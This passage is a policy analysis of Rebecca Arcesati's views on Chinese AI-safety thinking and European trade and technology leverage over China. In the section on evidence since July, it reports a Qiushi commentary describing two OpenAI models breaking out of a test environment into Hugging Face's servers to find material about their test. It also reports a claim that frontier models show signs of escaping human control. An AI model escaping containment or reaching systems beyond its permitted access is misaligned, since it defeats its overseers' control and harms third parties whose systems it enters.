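She still doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way that AI safety researchers abroad do. But Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), which may mean that he is concerned about flaws in the models themselves as well as how people use them. To support her doubt, she cites an essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech. She reads its idea of human control as including the preservation of human judgement and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose that kind of control even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

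She also doesn't think that policy settles the matter. Media outlets reported that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. It could do this because it fears what the models might do, or just to keep its technology at home.

The official summary of the speech slightly supports her caution. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) includes the passage on human control and the two kinds of risk, but leaves out the sentence on loss of control. An official who considered that sentence a major policy change would probably have kept it, although summaries always leave things out.

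Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was more inclined to see a change. In the same forum, she said that Chinese leaders used to mention AI safety briefly and late in their speeches, while Xi gave it a prominent place. He had also spent more time on it a few days earlier, at a national science conference. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes that earlier speech as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

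Lu attributes the change to Chinese models coming close to the frontier. While they lagged, Beijing could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as a problem for other countries. Now China has such models and wants foreign customers and governments to trust them. She leaves open whether the change is sincere, and adds that China still makes only modest demands on the developers of the underlying models.

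Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, was more interested in what regulators would do next. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, although Xi had recommitted China to open-source AI. She saw WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. China's earlier attempts to found such organisations had not gone especially well, and she wanted to see more countries join before believing in this one.

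These readings are compatible. Beijing could tighten its rules, as Schaefer expects, for the reputational reasons Lu gives, even if no leader believes that an AI system might develop its own aims. Only Arcesati tries to work out what the leaders believe, which is the hardest of these things to learn from a speech. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more hopeful. MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, so it has good reason to look for a willing partner in Beijing.

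### The evidence since July

Clearer statements soon followed. On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It discussed an accident at OpenAI in which two of the company's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material about the test they were taking. Zhong Yan explained the episode with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because it has no other goal. On this account, the models meant no harm and were only removing obstacles to their task.

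That is alignment risk in the ordinary Western sense, and Zhong Yan calls it 失控 ("loss of control"), the word Xi had used a week earlier. But Zhong Yan also blames the accident on America's market-led approach, and may be borrowing Bostrom's argument to criticise a rival without being very worried about the risk in China.

The November essay carries more weight because it appeared in the printed journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (on the practical challenges of governing AI globally) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an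 authoritative outlet.

Arcesati's doubt was reasonable in July, when she had one phrase from Xi and an essay that suggested a different reading, but it is harder to maintain now. At least some people who write for the party's leading journal understand alignment risk much as foreign researchers do, and its editors were willing to publish an essay expressing that view. This does not show that the leadership agrees. jacquesthibs notes that some may read that essay as the journal's own opinion, and that it contains no call to slow down.

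The passage is also a small part of a long essay that gives as much space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, proposes risk detection, shared tools for finding vulnerabilities, emergency response, and help for developing countries. It repeats Xi's demand that AI stay under human control, but includes no specific measures for a model with the wrong goals. Arcesati wrote in July that the thing to watch was whether Xi's words would speed up technical safety research or bring tighter regulation, which is still unclear from the two *Qiushi* texts.

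The follow-up resembles her December 2025 proposal in one way, by recommending that countries start with less sensitive subjects and build trust from there. But its examples are climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday applications, while hers were emergency plans for AI, safety research and model testing. European diplomats who accepted the Chinese order of topics could spend years on subjects like climate warnings before discussing loss of control of AI.

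## What does she advise European policymakers, and how does the advice reach them?

Most of Arcesati's advice to European governments concerns trade and technology, and only a small part concerns talks on AI safety. Since 2020 she has argued that Europe has more bargaining power over Beijing than it uses. Over time, she has shifted her emphasis from Europe's technology to its market as the source of that power.

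### Making access conditional

In 2020 Washington was cutting Chinese companies off from American technology, and Arcesati expected them to turn to Europe for replacements, as she wrote in a chapter for a September collection on Europe's China policy (MERICS, 2020). This worried her because Beijing used research partnerships, company takeovers and forced transfers to acquire foreign know-how. But China also wanted European help with intelligent manufacturing and the industrial internet, which connects machines in factories. In the web edition of her chapter, MERICS's *Competing with China in the digital age*, she proposed making access to such technology conditional. She did not set out the conditions, but they would probably concern funding, data and intellectual property protection, because she complained that European researchers got too little of these in return for working with China.

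A condition only works if Europe is prepared to refuse access when China does not meet it. If Europe did refuse, European companies would lose sales and universities would lose research partners.

Her idea also works only while China needs what Europe has, and it gives China another reason to become self-sufficient. The Martens Centre (2026), the think tank of Europe's main centre-right party, says that China's dependencies on Europe weaken every month and will probably be gone within a decade. Arcesati had seen the problem, and wrote in the same chapter that the EU was quickly losing ground in innovation and standards. The Martens Centre concludes that Europe must use its leverage or lose it, which is an argument against delay more than against her idea. The EU has since excluded Chinese entities from large parts of Horizon Europe, its research funding programme, which protects European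 research but leaves the EU with less access to offer China in negotiations.

By February 2025, Europe also had to worry about Washington. Arcesati and Hmaidi wrote the technology chapter of *Staying focused* (2025), a MERICS report by Bartsch, Fix and colleagues for the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of politicians and officials. One American rule lets Washington require a foreign company to get a US licence to export a foreign product made with American technology. The rule could in theory apply to most high-tech goods. Few European governments have the staff to judge such matters themselves, so Washington tends to decide for them.

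The two analysts wanted the EU to have its own export control strategy, with more technical experts in government, and to negotiate as a bloc. They asked Washington to say which of its controls serve national security and which serve American business. They also thought President Trump was unlikely to weaken existing controls significantly. That forecast proved wrong within months, when China used its hold on raw materials to make Washington soften restrictions on chip-design software, jet engines and some AI chips. This helps their case for a European strategy, because a government that only follows American controls has no policy of its own when Washington trades them away.

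### Rare earths and the Anti-Coercion Instrument

The materials were rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. From April 2025 foreign buyers of some of them needed a licence from China's commerce ministry. According to *Beijing hold'em*, a brief by the European Council on Foreign Relations, companies had to disclose sensitive commercial information to get one, and parts of European industry ran short. In September Arcesati and Jacob Gunter, who heads MERICS's economy programme, warned in *China's multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk* that Europe could not count on markets or on Beijing to solve the problem.

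In October Beijing went further and claimed jurisdiction over potentially any product in the world that contained Chinese rare earths or was made with related Chinese technology. MERICS's *How can the EU navigate China's rare earths export controls* explains that Beijing also restricted the technology for processing rare earths, which makes it harder for Europe to build its own industry.

In *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, Arcesati rejects two options for Europe. The first is to restrict its own high-tech exports until Beijing gives way. She thinks this would feed a spiral of retaliation and damage export controls, which exist to keep weapons and dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. National governments also issue the export licences, and they have struggled to coordinate even over Russia. The second option is to loosen European controls in the hope of better treatment. China probably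 wants the older type of chipmaking machine made by the Dutch company ASML, but American rules would be an obstacle to selling it. She objects above all to the precedent of giving up real security interests for an economic concession. China is also the main outside supporter of Russia's war, and in 2024 it shipped more than 4 billion US dollars' worth of especially sensitive dual-use goods to Russia.

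If anything, she would tighten export controls. Her evidence that they are loose is mixed. French dual-use licences for China doubled in value between 2022 and 2024, to about 16 percent of France's exports there, but German ones fell in number and value from 2021 to 2024. She also notes that the EU refused licences for only 0.03 percent of its global exports in 2022. That figure covers exports to all countries, and because most exports need no licence, it does not measure how often officials reject applications.

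Arcesati herself proposes using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since 2023 that lets the EU retaliate when another country uses economic pressure to force policy decisions on it. A qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has taken place. The law allows export controls in some cases, but she prefers measures against Chinese importers and investors, including duties, quotas and import licences. The EU has strong powers over trade, and China depends on exports for growth. In 2020 she wanted Europe to bargain with its technology, but she now considers the single market its strongest asset and would keep security-related technology out of the bargaining.

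Under Arcesati's plan, Europeans would pay more for some Chinese goods, and Beijing might well retaliate. She rejects export controls partly because they invite retaliation, but tariffs do too. China could answer a quota on its cars by withholding more rare earths, and European factories would probably run out of magnets before the quota did serious harm to Chinese carmakers. She says only that the measures should be proportionate. A better defence of her plan would be that a dispute over cars would cost money, while using export controls as a bargaining chip could give the Chinese military access to European technology.

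In a MERICS briefing, Gunter told companies and policymakers not to expect Beijing to negotiate away the Chinese controls, though it might grant faster licences to cooperative partners. If he is right, Arcesati's plan could still win quicker deliveries, but Europe would have to threaten Beijing again whenever the licences slowed.

She admits that her advice assumes brave politicians, and so far they have been cautious. Her comment came out on 29 October 2025. Trump and Xi agreed a truce the next day, which reduced the urgency. In June 2026 EU leaders again put off action against Chinese imports, according to the Semafor opinion piece *Europe is debating the terms of its industrial surrender*.

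### Chips, batteries and solar inverters

That same month Arcesati returned to Europe's dependence on China in *EU* (Arcesati, 2026), a chapter she wrote alone for *Fragmented Europe* (2026). The report, edited by Bernhard Bartsch and Claudia Wessling, comes from a network of European think tanks and covers 22 countries. Her chapter contains more diagnosis than advice.

Her first case is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of it under emergency powers, alleging that its chief executive had improperly transferred assets. Beijing responded by blocking shipments from Nexperia's plants in China. The company sent 70 to 80 percent of its wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to China for processing, testing and packaging. Carmakers and suppliers that had not prepared for this had to cut or suspend production.

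Arcesati concludes that all EU countries need strong and consistent screening of foreign investment. Such screening might have prevented Chinese ownership of Nexperia, but it does not help with chips that European companies already send to China for packaging. In 2020 she thought that enforcing EU rules in the single market was unlikely to provoke much of a backlash from China. Nexperia is not an exact test of that view because the Dutch used a national law, but she would probably be less confident now.

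She expects the dependence on older types of chip to get worse, citing a European shortfall of 12.7 million wafers a year by 2030. The German car industry's association made that estimate in 2023, and its members would benefit if governments paid for new chip factories. She also acknowledges that Chinese competition could shrink European industry so much that it needs fewer chips.

Europe wants Chinese battery technology. Chinese companies make 65 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and several EU countries are competing for their factories. MERICS's *China Europe 360°* (2026) quotes the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asking for more Chinese investment that would "transfer some technologies". The Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank, describes Europe's approach as conflicted, since it blocks Chinese takeovers in high-tech sectors but courts Chinese investment in batteries.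 CER (2026) also reports that the EU is preparing to make technology transfer a condition for some new plants.

Arcesati sees the point of common conditions, which would stop governments from undercutting each other. But Beijing has put several battery technologies under export control, so a Chinese company may be unable to hand them over even if it agrees to. Her October plan also faces a difficulty, because a government that hopes for a Chinese battery factory will hesitate to vote for measures against Chinese investors.

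Her third case is the solar inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. More than 80 percent of Europe's inverters come from China. Manufacturers need remote access to update them, and in principle someone could also use that access to switch them off. Under a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the Commission could restrict such products across the bloc. Arcesati writes that Lithuania banned Chinese inverters in 2023, but the article she cites is from November 2024, and its headline describes a ban on remote Chinese access to solar, wind and storage devices. The difference matters because cutting off remote access is much cheaper than replacing the equipment.

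She acknowledges that reducing these dependencies is expensive, since it requires new chip factories and green industries at a time when governments are also asking their citizens to pay for more defence. Some countries also fear that naming a Chinese supplier as a risk would damage their relations with Beijing. Bartsch and Wessling show that European governments view China very differently. Lithuania is among the most alarmed, while Spain still sees Chinese investment as a way to modernise its industry, and Romania has hardly discussed the risks.

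Some people in Brussels worry more about the US than about China. Jacob Kirkegaard, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, told Semafor that "the sharp edge of the tech discussion here is actually aimed at the US". Arcesati agrees that Europeans are rethinking their reliance on American chip designers and cloud companies, and that Trump's policies make it costlier to depend less on China. But she does not think those policies change what European governments believe about the risks from China. She may be right, but officials have limited time and money, and what they spend on replacing American cloud services is not available for inverters.

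### Who pays for the advice, and who hears it

Much of her work reaches governments because they paid for it. The earliest example is *Managing Economic Cooperation and Competition with China* (Huotari, Weidenfeld and Arcesati, 2020), a trade policy report that Finland's foreign ministry supported. The three analysts collected comments at a workshop in Brussels in September 2019. According to MERICS, the German economics ministry commissioned the May 2020 study of China's digital platforms, which she wrote with colleagues. The German Foreign Office supported *AI Entanglements*, and MERICS held a round table on its subject in Berlin in September 2023.

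The largest documented grant is for the China Tech Observatory, which tracks Chinese progress in six areas, including AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. MERICS (2024) announced that the German research ministry would provide about 460,000 euros over three years. The yearly amount is just under 4 percent of the institute's 2024 budget. Arcesati covers the regulation of AI and of internet and communications technology. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the research minister at the time, said the project would help Germany assess the risks of working with China. The observatory has a newsletter and publishes its findings online, where other governments, including China's, can read them.

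EU money supported her 2025 paper on frontier AI, which appeared in a collection from the EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges (2025). The same chapter contains a paper by the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, so the project gave her Chinese readers as well. The Horizon Europe project "Dealing with a Resurgent China" supported *Avoiding a race to the bottom*. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists country profiles, foresight workshops and a closing conference in Brussels among that project's planned results.

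She also talks to officials directly, which is presumably easier because she works in Brussels. In her EU chapter, she mentions conversations there with officials who were acutely worried about whether the EU could act quickly enough, but she does not name them or their departments.

Evidence that anyone followed her advice is much harder to find. Gunter, not Arcesati, spoke for MERICS at a European Parliament hearing in November 2025, and no known EU or German policy document credits her with an idea. Others also make the case for using Europe's leverage. The EU's own Institute for Security Studies published a paper on how to do it, Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig's *China* (2026).

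Her documented media presence is mainly in specialist outlets such as *The Diplomat*, ChinaFile and the podcast Geoeconomic Competition. *La sfida tecnologica della Cina cambia il rapporto dell'Italia con Pechino* (Rossi, 2026), an article about *Fragmented Europe* on the Italian site Formiche, discusses Italy, the subject of Insisa's chapter.

MERICS says it keeps sole editorial control despite its public funding, refuses funding intended to control the direction or findings of its research, and does not lobby on specific legislation. Its agreements with funders may not prescribe findings or prevent it from publishing them. The EU-funded comment carries a notice that the views are the author's own.

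These rules protect the findings better than they protect the choice of questions. MERICS competes for public grants, so it has good reason to propose subjects that ministries already care about. A project on the risks of Chinese technology is easier to fund in Berlin today than one on whether governments exaggerate those risks. Some of the advice also involves a mild conflict of interest. In 2020 Arcesati supported a larger budget for Horizon Europe, which later helped fund her work. In a comment partly funded by the programme, she urged the Commission to make fuller use of its trade powers. She had ordinary reasons for both positions, and nothing suggests that a funder asked her to take them.

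Her record gives some reassurance. In the same comment, she calls the EU and its member states ill-prepared and suggests that the German government still approves far more sensitive exports than it refuses. In *AI Entanglements*, she and her colleagues counted a paper from the German military's own university among the problem cases, although a German ministry supported their study.
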